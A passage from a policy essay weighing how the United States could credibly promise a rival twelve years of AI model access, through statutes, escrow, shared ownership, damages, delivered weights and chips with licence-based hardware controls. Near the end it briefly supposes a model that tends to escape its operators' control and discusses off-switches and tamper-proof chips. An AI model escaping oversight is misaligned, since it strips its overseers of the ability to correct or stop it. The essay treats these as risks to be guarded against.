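| Stops three in five cancellations at a change of term | 0.2 | 5% | 80 | 44 |
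| Stops three in five cancellations at any time | 0.2 | 2% | 90 | 62 |

In the second row the rival would still refuse, because 44 is less than the 50 it gives up. The law has to restrain the president who signed the deal as well as his successors. On paper, Section 1250A does this because it applies to every president, while the AUKUS authority leaves each one free to choose.

Nobody knows whether a real statute would stop three in five of the presidents who would otherwise leave, because only one law has forbidden an exit and no president has defied it. The trouble of a court case would probably deter a successor who cared little about the deal. One who had campaigned against it could cite the 2020 opinion, and the courts might take longer to decide than the rival could wait. A reduction from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore looks optimistic if Congress only bans leaving. It is more plausible if Congress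 also requires licensing of the service, provides money that does not expire and gives a supplier the right to sue.

### Would the Senate agree?

The Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). As of 4 November, they and their independent allies had 54 seats and the Republicans 44, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The Democrats also won the House. If all hundred senators voted, a treaty would need at least eleven Republican votes if the Democrats took both undecided seats, and at least thirteen if they took neither. A bill would need four to six Republican votes to end debate, and then the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

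Thirteen Republicans voted for New START in December 2010, when the Senate approved it 71 to 26. The treaty limited American and Russian weapons equally and gave Russia no technology. Barack Obama promised to spend heavily on nuclear weapons to win votes for it. Twelve of the thirteen have since left the Senate or, like Susan Collins of Maine, lost their seats in November.

A president would also have to want the deal, and Trump does not. The new Congress is more likely to tighten chip controls than to promise access. If a Democratic president proposed the bargain after 2028, Republicans could probably block a treaty. Legislators have been willing to stop presidents from abandoning allies, but 28 senators opposed even that in 2023. I think the chance that this Congress approves a twelve-year promise to supply a rival with the best American models is close to zero.

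A narrower law has better prospects, particularly as part of the defence act that Congress passes every year, which included both the NATO ban and the submarine sale. It might protect access to medical models, or shared methods for testing dangerous models. Support from American companies would help. American manufacturers lobbied for the Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Before that vote, senators voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China should not receive the easier terms given to developing countries.

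## Escrow, shared ownership and compensation

A law against cancelling the twelve-year offer works only if presidents obey it or courts enforce it. Washington could instead let future presidents end the offer but make doing so very expensive. Its longest experience with this approach comes from an agreement with Iran that predates the nuclear deal and has outlasted seven presidents.

### The money that brought the hostages home

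In November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian government assets. By January 1981 Iran wanted its money back and the United States wanted the 52 remaining hostages released, but neither would act first. Algeria mediated and issued two declarations that each side accepted separately. Carter committed the United States to these Algiers Accords on 19 January, his last full day in office, through a sole executive agreement made without the Senate's consent.

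The exchange used escrow, with a third party holding the money. American banks and the Federal Reserve sent almost $8 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England paid out about $3.7 billion to repay Iran's loans from groups of banks and about $2.9 billion to Iran. Another $1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts. The hostages flew out minutes after Ronald Reagan took office, so he inherited the rest of the bargain.

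The rest concerned American companies and citizens who were suing Iran over broken contracts and seized property. The Accords moved their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, where each government chose three members and the other three came from other countries. Washington had to release most of Iran's remaining assets in American banks, and $1 billion of that went into a security account at a Dutch bank to pay the tribunal's awards to Americans. Whenever awards drew the account below $500 million, Iran had to refill it.

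Reagan's officials spent a month reviewing the Accords and said they would not have bargained for hostages this way, but they carried them out. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm owed about $3.4 million for work on an Iranian nuclear power project, sued to keep its case in American courts and preserve its hold on Iranian assets. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against the firm, finding that an emergency-powers statute let the president cancel its hold on the assets. No statute specifically let him end the lawsuits, but the Court allowed that too, partly because claimants could go to the tribunal instead.

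The tribunal has since decided almost 4,000 cases and awarded Americans more than $2 billion. Later presidents defended the Accords even against Americans. When former hostages sued Iran, George W. Bush's administration told the court that Carter had given up their right to sue, and an appeals court dismissed the case in 2003.

The Accords probably lasted because the hardest exchange was over in a day, leaving later presidents little to cancel. The rest mostly helped Americans, since a president who abandoned the tribunal would have cut American companies off from an account funded with Iranian money. Congress never had to appropriate money to set up the arrangement, because the funds were Iran's.

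That last advantage is also the main weakness of the Accords as a model. The security account protected Americans against Iran, but Washington deposited nothing to protect Iran. Its promise not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs carried no penalty and did not prevent decades of new sanctions or the air strikes of 2025 and 2026. Washington also promised to return Iranian property, but only as far as existing American law allowed, and it used that condition to keep military equipment. In 1988 the tribunal held that Washington had to compensate Iran for the equipment it withheld. A related dispute, over $400 million that Iran had left in an American fund for buying arms, ended only in January 2016, when the United States returned the money with $1.3 billion in interest.

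Iran stopped refilling the account to the agreed level in 1992, and the tribunal confirmed in 2000 that Iran was obliged to keep refilling it. But by 1992 most of the American companies had already been through the tribunal and been paid from the account.

### A tenth of the factory and none of the uranium

Iran had also tried owning part of its supplier. In the 1970s France and several partners were building a plant at Tricastin, in southern France, to enrich uranium for power stations. A company called Eurodif owned the plant. The shah's government lent about $1 billion towards construction and took 40 per cent of a Franco-Iranian company that held a quarter of Eurodif. Iran therefore indirectly owned a tenth of the plant, and it had a contract to buy a tenth of the output.

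Production began in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government rejected the shah's nuclear programme, so it cancelled the contract, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed damages and persuaded a French court to block repayment in the meantime. The loan, which was meant to guarantee Iran's place in the project, was instead held as security for Eurodif's claims. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that a foreign state's immunity did not protect assets connected with the commercial deal in dispute.

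Iran later changed its mind about nuclear power and asked for enriched uranium, but France refused. France repaid part of the loan in 1986 and 1987, while armed groups linked to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. The two governments settled the rest in December 1991, and Iran recovered about $1.6 billion in all, including interest. Iran remained a shareholder but never received enriched uranium.

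Iran's shares in Eurodif entitled it to part of the profits and, indirectly, a tenth of the votes. Its uranium depended on a separate supply contract and on the French government's willingness to let it leave, and those votes could not change either. The plant was in France and had other customers. Because Iran had broken its contract first, Eurodif is a better example of what an owner can enforce after a political break than of a supplier cheating a faithful partner. Iran got its money back after twelve years, and its officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

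A rival that bought a tenth of an American AI company would be in much the same position in year five. It would still be a shareholder, but a new president could refuse the licence it needs to use the company's models.

### Votes instead of shares alone

Shared ownership protects a partner better when decisions that matter to it require its votes. The usual example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own the system jointly. They contributed capital and paid to use the system, and received service, a return on investment and free access to the technical information.

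*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's voting rules. Votes were allocated by use of the system, which gave the United States about 60 per cent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so Washington had to win over some Europeans. If members were still deadlocked after sixty days on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

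The interim agreements obliged the United States to negotiate with its partners permanent agreements that it expected to be less favourable. It kept this unusual promise under a different president. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40 per cent and took management of the satellite system away from COMSAT, an American company. The United States had reason to accept these terms, since it needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and build ground stations, and, as Forethought argues, a system it imposed alone would have been poor propaganda in the Cold War.

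Votes in Intelsat gave the partners no influence over what the United States alone controlled. France and West Germany had no rocket of their own to launch their Symphonie satellites in the early 1970s, and Washington agreed to launch the satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. Europe responded by building the Ariane rocket.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The paper proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

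| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who runs the work | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition | One or more companies under contract |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% on some matters after sixty days | Several bodies, one of them with one vote per country | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founding members |

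Countries outside the project that stop training the most advanced models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted model access, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty, and some of the equity. This is close to the twelve-year offer with shares added. Whether a country is in good standing would be a major decision, so a new American president who wanted to cut off the rival would need five other founders to agree. This requirement would lower the rival's reversal risk more than anything else in the proposal.

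However, the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the second test. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and the project counted only the countries' votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, just over two thirds, and could expel the rival on its own.

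The project would reserve 10 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, half shared equally among them and half in proportion to population. A rival with a sixth of the world's people would get a stake of less than 1 per cent, though it could join and buy more.

To protect the founders against the United States, the proposal would put half the computing power outside America, divide the model weights among the founders and give each government a switch that could shut down the data centres. A later annotated version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes that the United States might not accept shared switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. The author is also now more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The rival would not be a founder, so if Washington broke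 its promise, the rival would have to hope that America's allies would damage their own investment to punish Washington.

### Can property protect what treaties do not?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership of advanced AI through ordinary shares. Private companies would continue to develop the AI, and anyone in the world, including rival governments, could invest in them, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for each country. The American government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign owners to sell.

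Bostrom contrasts treaties, which Congress can easily override, with property, which the Fifth Amendment protects by requiring due process and fair compensation when the government takes it. His examples of broken treaties include the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, which guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. The army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. With interest, the fund now holds around $2 billion. The example supports Bostrom's preference for property law because the constitutional claim succeeded where the treaty had failed, although it took about a century and produced only money.

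He also suggests ways to discourage a government from seizing a successful AI company, including public pledges, lobbying and holding companies abroad. The company could keep data centres and model weights in other countries, so that a government could not seize everything. His most distinctive suggestion is to let influential people invest, in the United States and elsewhere. Wealthy Americans who owned the same shares as foreigners would resist a confiscation that threatened their own property. Multinational companies do something similar when they bring prominent local families into projects in countries with weak courts.

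This protection covers a rival's shares but not its access to the company's service. A successor who stopped exports to the rival would take none of its property and would owe no compensation, while the company might keep making money elsewhere. Bostrom accepts that Washington could still restrict sales abroad. He doubts that shares would at present persuade rivals to give up their own AI programmes, but expects them to reduce a rival's urgency a little.

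The shares are also less safe for a rival government than for a private investor. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that the due process clause does not protect foreign states as "persons", although Bostrom counts them among the owners who could sue. Presidents can freeze foreign assets in an emergency, as Carter did. In 2012 Congress gave victims of terrorism about $1.75 billion of the Iranian central bank's bonds in New York, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). A rival government could keep its shares through private citizens or funds in third countries, but it would then have less control over how the shares were voted.

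Shares have one advantage over a fixed sum, which is that their value would rise with the American lead. A rival that lost its access in year eight, when American AI was earning enormous profits, would at least own part of those profits. But more valuable shares would also be more tempting to a president.

### Suing for a broken promise

The government can also promise to pay damages, as any party to a contract can. The leading case began in the 1980s, when hundreds of American savings banks were failing and regulators lacked the money to close them. Regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones by letting them count the resulting losses as capital. In 1989 Congress outlawed the practice, and regulators seized several banks that no longer had enough capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the government had broken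 its contracts and owed damages. Under the lead opinion's reasoning, Congress could still change the law, but the contracts made the government bear the cost if it did.

A promise to pay damages is the kind the rival needs, since it leaves each new Congress and president in control of policy. No later Congress has to appropriate the money either, because a permanent fund pays court judgments against the United States. The $1.3 billion in interest that Iran received in 2016 came from that fund.

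The rival would need an unusual contract, though. Standard government contracts let the government cancel "for convenience", paying for work already done but not for lost profits. The government is also generally not liable when a "public and general" act, such as a law that affects everybody, happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. Most of the justices rejected that defence in *Winstar*, some because the 1989 law had largely relieved the government of its own promises. A president who closed the most capable models to all foreigners, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, would have a stronger defence. The contract would therefore have to rule out cancellation for convenience and require the government to pay if it stopped for any reason.

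The rival might also have no court that can hear its claim, because the federal court that hears most large contract claims cannot hear one that depends on a treaty. A careful negotiator would therefore keep the contract separate from the agreement it supports. American courts seldom order the government to perform a contract, and they are slow to award money. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in *Winstar*, won $909 million in 1999, lost most of it on appeal, and ended up with $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after the law changed. If a rival values money 10 per cent less for each year it is delayed, damages of 40 that arrive ten years late are worth about 14.

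Arbitration abroad would take the case away from American judges. Courts in some 170 countries have to enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention. But a state that agrees to arbitrate does not necessarily agree to let the winner seize its property, and embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves are normally protected from seizure. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who were still looking for Russian assets to seize a decade later. The claimants in The Hague did much better because the money to pay them was already in a Dutch account.

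### A deposit behind the AI offer

The United States could put its own money into such an account. Suppose it deposits 40, equal to four years of model access, with a third party. It gets the deposit back if it keeps the connection open for twelve years, but the rival receives the money if a president cancels before then.

At h = 0.5, there is a 75 per cent chance that Washington cancels at one of the two changes of term, so the deposit raises the offer's expected value to the rival from 70 to 100. If the rival would lose a further 60 from cancellation, the deposit raises that value from 25 to 55. The rival gives up 50 by halting its programme, so in this second case it would accept only with the deposit.

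| | Reversal risk h | Value of the offer | Value if cancellation costs the rival 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 0.5 | 70 | 25 |
| Deposit of 40 that deters nobody | 0.5 | 100 | 55 |
| Deposit of 40 that stops three in five cancellations | 0.2 | 112 | 90 |

The deposit in the middle row would work even if the rival did not trust future presidents. A law against leaving helps the rival only if it changes what a president does, whereas a deposit pays the rival if he leaves anyway. The deposit would also cover cancellations between elections. If the earlier 5 per cent risk applied in each year between elections, Washington would have to deposit about 48 before the rival accepted.

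A deposit should also persuade some presidents not to cancel. In the earlier example of a growing American lead, Washington cancelled because doing so saved it 40 and lost it only 15 in cooperation. With 40 in escrow, it would lose 55 by cancelling, so the president would do better to continue.

Too large a deposit could reward the rival for provoking a cancellation. To compensate the rival fully, Washington would need to pay 140 for a cancellation after year four and 100 for one after year eight. But a rival that had secretly kept its research team together would lose only 110 from the earlier cancellation, so it would gain 30. The account's holder would therefore need to judge who had broken the deal. This would be harder than Algeria's task of confirming that 52 people had left Iran, because the holder would have to decide whether a slower service amounted to cancellation and whether a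 suspicious data centre amounted to cheating.

It is also hard to find a holder that Washington cannot pressure. In September 2023 about $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, for Iran to spend on food and medicine. Within weeks, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said that Qatar had agreed to keep Iran from using it. Washington could put the same pressure on any bank that needs dollars. A country with little to fear from Washington would be a safer holder for the rival, but Congress would be very unlikely to agree to send the deposit there. Carter used Iran's own money, but a president making this offer would need Congress to appropriate the deposit first.

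Patell and Guest consider escrow for a harder problem, a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, and find it unclear when the money should be returned. If Washington recovered its deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the next day to break the promise. The problem is smaller for a twelve-year access deal, which has a natural end, but the rival would still be behind in AI when the deal ended. The escrow holder could keep part of the deposit for a few more years while the rival rebuilt its programme.

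One proposal is to use computing power as the deposit instead of money. The United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for its own work. The chips could stay there indefinitely without sitting idle, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.

### If the lead became decisive

These examples all assume that cancelling saves Washington 40. If American AI advanced until dominating the rival was worth 200, and the loss of cooperation still amounted to only 15, the deposit would have to exceed 185, more than the whole twelve-year offer was worth at the start. Because economic growth could make a fixed deposit trivial, Patell and Guest suggest raising it as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.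 Shares and chips would keep pace with growth better than cash, but Washington's gain from breaking its word might still grow faster than their value.

The payment would also be worth less to a rival that could no longer buy comparable AI elsewhere or catch up on its own. Like the Sioux, the rival would have a growing account that it could not spend on what it had lost.

Finally, a state with overwhelming power might take the deposit back. Patell and Guest answer that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack on the rival began, which would force Washington to strike the rival and the holder at once. That might work for chips, but it would not protect money in a bank that Washington could threaten without using military force.

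No sum would be a reliable safeguard against a lead of that kind, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to give up control of so much money. But a deposit need not be effective forever. They propose returning it only some years after American AI passes an agreed threshold, which would give other countries time to advance their own programmes or negotiate new terms. For the AI bargain, this would work only if the rival could resume training before the deposit was returned.

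## Delivering capability that cannot be taken back

A deposit pays the rival after a president has cancelled. Washington could instead give the rival something useful that it would still have in year five, whatever a later president decides. The table lists the main forms of sharing, starting with those a president could stop most easily.

| What the rival receives | How a later president could stop it | What it still depends on | What happens to its value after a cut-off |
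|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models in American data centres | Close the account | The connection, the American operator and new models | Gone the same day |
| Models in American-run data centres abroad | Order the operator to delete the weights | American staff and software | Gone within days |
| Chips with expiring licences | Stop renewing the licences | New licences and software updates | Gone when the last licence runs out |
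| Chips without remote controls | Withhold parts, updates and newer chips | Spare parts, software and replacements | Falls over several years |
| Model weights | Withhold the next model | Enough chips to run them | Falls as newer models appear |
| Trained people and published methods | Nothing | Chips, data and money | Falls slowest |

Putting American models in a data centre on the rival's territory gives the rival little protection, because the American company running the software can still delete the weights. The rival could respond by seizing the building and the chips, so each side would hold something the other wanted.

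Hardware that the buyer controls can stay in use for decades after relations with the seller break down. The United States sold the shah's Iran 79 F-14 fighters and cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some of the jets flying for about forty years by stripping other aircraft, smuggling parts and making its own. AI chips would lose their value faster, since large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years.

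Delivered equipment is a weaker guarantee if it needs regular resupply. In 1963 the United States promised India thirty years of fuel for two American reactors at Tarapur. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept full international inspection. The American shipments stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. India still had the reactors, but it needed fuel from another supplier to run them.

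Nobody can recall weights once they are delivered, but they lose value as better models appear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model loses half its value to the rival each year after deliveries stop. A single copy delivered at the start would be worth about 20 over the twelve years, compared with 120 for access that stayed up to date. If Washington delivered a new copy every year, the rival could keep using the last one after a cancellation. At h = 0.5, that would raise the offer's value from 70 to about 77, or to about 93 if models lost only a fifth of their value each year.

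How fast a model loses value also depends on its use. A model that reads X-rays well will read them just as well in five years, but one that defends a power grid against hackers has to keep up with the models the hackers use.

Knowledge lasts longest. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere still build on it. People also take knowledge with them when they leave a country. Qian Xuesen studied and worked on rockets in the United States for fifteen years before officials accused him of communism. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

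### Earlier benefits and a slower halt

Washington can also reduce the rival's risk by delivering more of the benefits in the first term. Under the schedule described earlier, it delivers benefits worth 80 in that term and 20 in each of the next two, which raises the offer's value at h = 0.5 from 70 to 95. After the rival subtracts its expected loss from cancellation, the remainder just covers what it gives up by halting.

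This front-loading moves the risk to Washington. By the end of year four, Washington would have delivered two thirds of the benefits but received one third of the restraint, and the rival would have little left to gain by continuing.

Washington would have to front-load benefits that keep some value for later, such as money, chips and trained engineers. The rival cannot store model access, so doubling its access in year one helps only if it has twice as much work for the models.

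In a staged exchange, the rival also gives up its programme gradually. Suppose it halts a third of its programme in each term, so that it would lose 20 if the deal were cancelled after year four and 40 if it were cancelled after year eight. Its expected loss at h = 0.5 falls from 45 to 20, and the offer is worth 50 instead of 25 even if the benefits arrive evenly. The negotiators could divide the halt into stages by limiting the size of training runs and lowering the limit at each stage, without breaking up any team. Each stage would need a date, which the stages offered to the Soviet Union in 1946 lacked, and a test that both sides accept.

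The drawback is that Washington would not get a full halt until year nine. If it most fears what the rival could build in the next four years, a staged halt would give it the least protection during that period.

### Halting without dismantling

The rival can protect itself by keeping the means to start again, as Iran tried to do when it asked to store its centrifuges. In the running example, an agreement that openly let the rival keep a research team would halve its loss from cancellation to 30. That would raise the offer's value at h = 0.5 from 25 to 47.5 without Washington delivering anything more. If Washington also delivered a new copy of the weights each year, the offer would be worth about 55, more than the 50 the rival gives up.

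Its data centres could stay open too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes monitoring under which a country's declared chips may run existing models but not carry out large training runs. This works only if inspectors have located nearly all the country's AI chips.

One way to let chips run AI models but not train them is to limit the connections between the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this without reading any of the rival's code. If Washington cancelled the deal, engineers could reconnect the groups far sooner than they could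 build new data centres.

Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with as few as about 5,000 chips. A rival that can restart quickly would also give Washington less warning if it broke the deal. And its programme would fall behind, because its engineers would be maintaining skills from the year of the halt while American developers moved on.

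Capability that the rival keeps could also deter a president from cancelling. In the earlier example of a growing American lead, cancelling saved Washington 40 and lost it 15 in cooperation. If the rival then restarted quickly and Washington lost another 30 as a result, for instance because it had to spend more on staying ahead, the total loss of 45 would exceed the 40 saved, and the president would do better to keep the promise.

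### Foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest call a step that makes a promise extremely difficult or impossible to break a "foreclosure guarantee." For example, the United States might guarantee its restraint by building AI systems that lack threatening abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that reliably refuse to use those abilities even when an operator asks.

They see four difficulties. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Other governments would have to confirm that the models they knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. A harmless model could still help to invent technologies that the United States then used aggressively. A model might also help to build a successor without the restriction, and ensuring that every model passed it on would lock in behaviour that people might later need to correct.

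More speculatively, Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The locks that prevent anyone from firing American nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the government as a whole. Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically disable American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if it detected an American first strike.

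A promise to share AI is easier to make irreversible than a promise of restraint, because once the rival has a model's weights, Washington cannot take them back. But a new president in year five could still withhold every model that American companies built after he took office, and within a few years those would be the ones that mattered.

### Chips with the agreement built in

Hardware might bind a president more tightly than a statute could. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. This processor could check what the chip was computing, encrypt data leaving the chip, sign statements that outsiders could verify, and block computations that broke agreed rules. The device would erase its secret keys if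 someone tried to open the case. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that promises about future use need a stronger response to tampering, which would permanently disable the chip before an attacker could bypass the rules.

Controlled deployment is the use that matters most for the AI bargain. An American developer would encrypt a model so that only particular chips, installed in the rival's data centre, could run it. The rival could use the model without the developer reading its questions, but could not copy the weights, retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access".

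Whether the access is irrevocable depends on whether the chips need a licence. An order to stop sent over the network would be useless, because the chip's owner could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip works while it holds a current licence, and the issuer stops it by not sending another. Designers could also build permanent permission for some uses into the chip, such as running one named model with its safeguards in place, and those uses would continue after the licence expired.

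*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a rule that would also cover future models, under which American chips would not run a newly trained model for customers until its developer had shared it with particular other governments. A president who wanted to withhold the model from the rival would then have to withhold it from Americans too. Aarne and Petrie think the rule would be hard to implement without a trusted third party, and that governments would more likely use other means to enforce sharing, perhaps at a market price.

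### Who would hold the keys

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a few major states or blocs could act as "approvers", all of whom would have to sign any change to the rules on the chips. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. If the approvers could not agree on the next version, a smaller number of them could extend the current one, so that no single approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. An American president could block changes to the rules but could not rewrite them alone.

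The number of signatures a licence requires matters just as much. If every government has to sign, any one of them can stop the rival's chips, but if one signature from the group is enough, a rival with its own key could sign for itself and keep its chips running indefinitely.

Between those extremes, suppose that Washington, the rival and three other governments each hold a key, and a licence needs three signatures. A president could stop the rival's chips only if two of the three other governments joined him. Suppose also a 50 per cent chance that the next president wants to. If each of the three governments independently follows Washington 30 per cent of the time, the chance that the chips stop is about 11 per cent. If each follows 60 per cent of the time, it is about 32 per cent. The higher figure may be more realistic, because Washington could press all three at once.

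The rival would also have to believe that nobody held a secret key. Aarne and Petrie mention old suspicions that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

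Even so, a country that can make chips could leave the system by making new chips without guarantee processors. That would take time, giving others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that governments might deliberately keep it that way.

They also model whether a state would gain by breaking out of an agreement and racing. Staying in is worth 1, and winning the race is worth U. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone is p, and the chance that the first state to break out wins is w. A state gains by breaking out only if U × (1 − p) × w is greater than 1. If U is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, w must be above 74 per cent.

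From this they conclude that strict rules enforced by chips could be less stable than a system in which chips only report what they are doing. A state that had secretly learned to defeat the locks could build a lead while the others were still trying to unlock their own chips. If the chips only reported, the others could start racing again as soon as they detected the violation. But this argument assumes that both sides can race. A rival that had dismantled its programme could not respond at once, so for the AI bargain, reporting chips would work well only if the rival had kept the means to restart.

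### What engineers have built

Some of the parts exist. Nvidia's chips offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip processes it and lets outsiders check how the chip is set up. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that it did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Researchers have also used it in a prototype that tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration, on Nvidia's H100 chips, of checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a known server.

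The parts a sharing agreement would need most are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares twenty mechanisms and finds that most of those ready for use only monitor chips or support administrative rules. Meters that record how much computing a chip has done, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches are still in research and development. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that protection strong enough to resist a determined government could take several years.

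American policy is moving towards controls that only Washington would hold. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require makers of advanced chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere unauthorised. Officials would also study whether to add other mechanisms, which could include a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text does not require a kill switch or any other feature that hinders a chip.

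A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

Foreign buyers already distrust such controls. Nvidia denies that its chips contain kill switches, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the company fears losing overseas customers' trust and, with it, some of its market. The Chinese government also opposes location checks, which use a timing test that cannot switch anything off. If these checks cause this much suspicion, a chip that needs an American licence every three months would be much harder to present as a lasting promise.

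### Access that Washington may need to stop

A president who wants to keep the promise may still have good reasons to cut off access. The rival might use a model to attack another country's computers, or thieves might steal the weights. Researchers might also discover that a model is far more dangerous than anyone thought when Washington agreed to share it, which is why Petrie and colleagues warn that permanent approval is risky. In June 2026 American officials could suspend Fable 5 within three days of its release only because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

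The more easily Washington can stop access in these cases, the more easily a new president who merely dislikes the deal can stop it too. The length of a licence roughly measures this conflict. Suppose the rival's chips always hold licences for a fixed period ahead, and Washington cannot stop the chips before those licences expire. The table gives the offer's value at h = 0.5 under two assumptions about the model on the chips after a cancellation.

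| Licences held in advance | Longest wait before Washington can stop a dangerous use | Value if the model keeps its worth | Value if the model loses half its worth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Three months | 72 | 71 |
| Two years | Two years | 85 | 76 |
| Four years | Four years | 100 | 77 |
| The whole twelve years | No way to stop it | 120 | 77 |

If models improve so fast that an old one loses half its worth each year, a two-year licence gives the rival nearly as much as a permanent one, because it covers the years in which the model is still worth having. If models keep their worth for longer, each extra year of guaranteed access is as dangerous for Washington as it is valuable to the rival. Even two years is a very long time to wait for a licence to expire if the rival is using the model to plan a biological attack.

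A joint body that holds the keys could separate some of these cases. If two governments discovered that a model tended to escape its operators' control, both would want it switched off, and the same might be true if criminals had stolen a copy that still needed licences. But if Washington accused the rival of misuse, the rival would refuse to sign, and the other members would have to judge secret evidence quickly. A joint body would therefore work best against dangers that both sides feared, and it would be least effective against misuse by the rival, which Washington would fear most.

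Such a body could write its emergency powers narrowly. For example, it might let any one member pause a model for thirty days, but require a majority to extend the pause and require Washington to supply a substitute of similar quality during it. A president could still misuse the thirty days, but after that he could not cite an emergency unless he persuaded other members that there was one.

### Older and narrower models

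Washington could reduce the danger by sharing only models that are a generation or two behind. By then researchers would know more about what the models could do, and defenders would have had time to prepare. But if models lose half their value in a year, a one-year delay would halve the value of the offer. A new copy each year would be worth about 39 at h = 0.5 instead of 77, and the rival would refuse. An older model might also be little better than those anyone can download for free, including the open models that Chinese companies publish.

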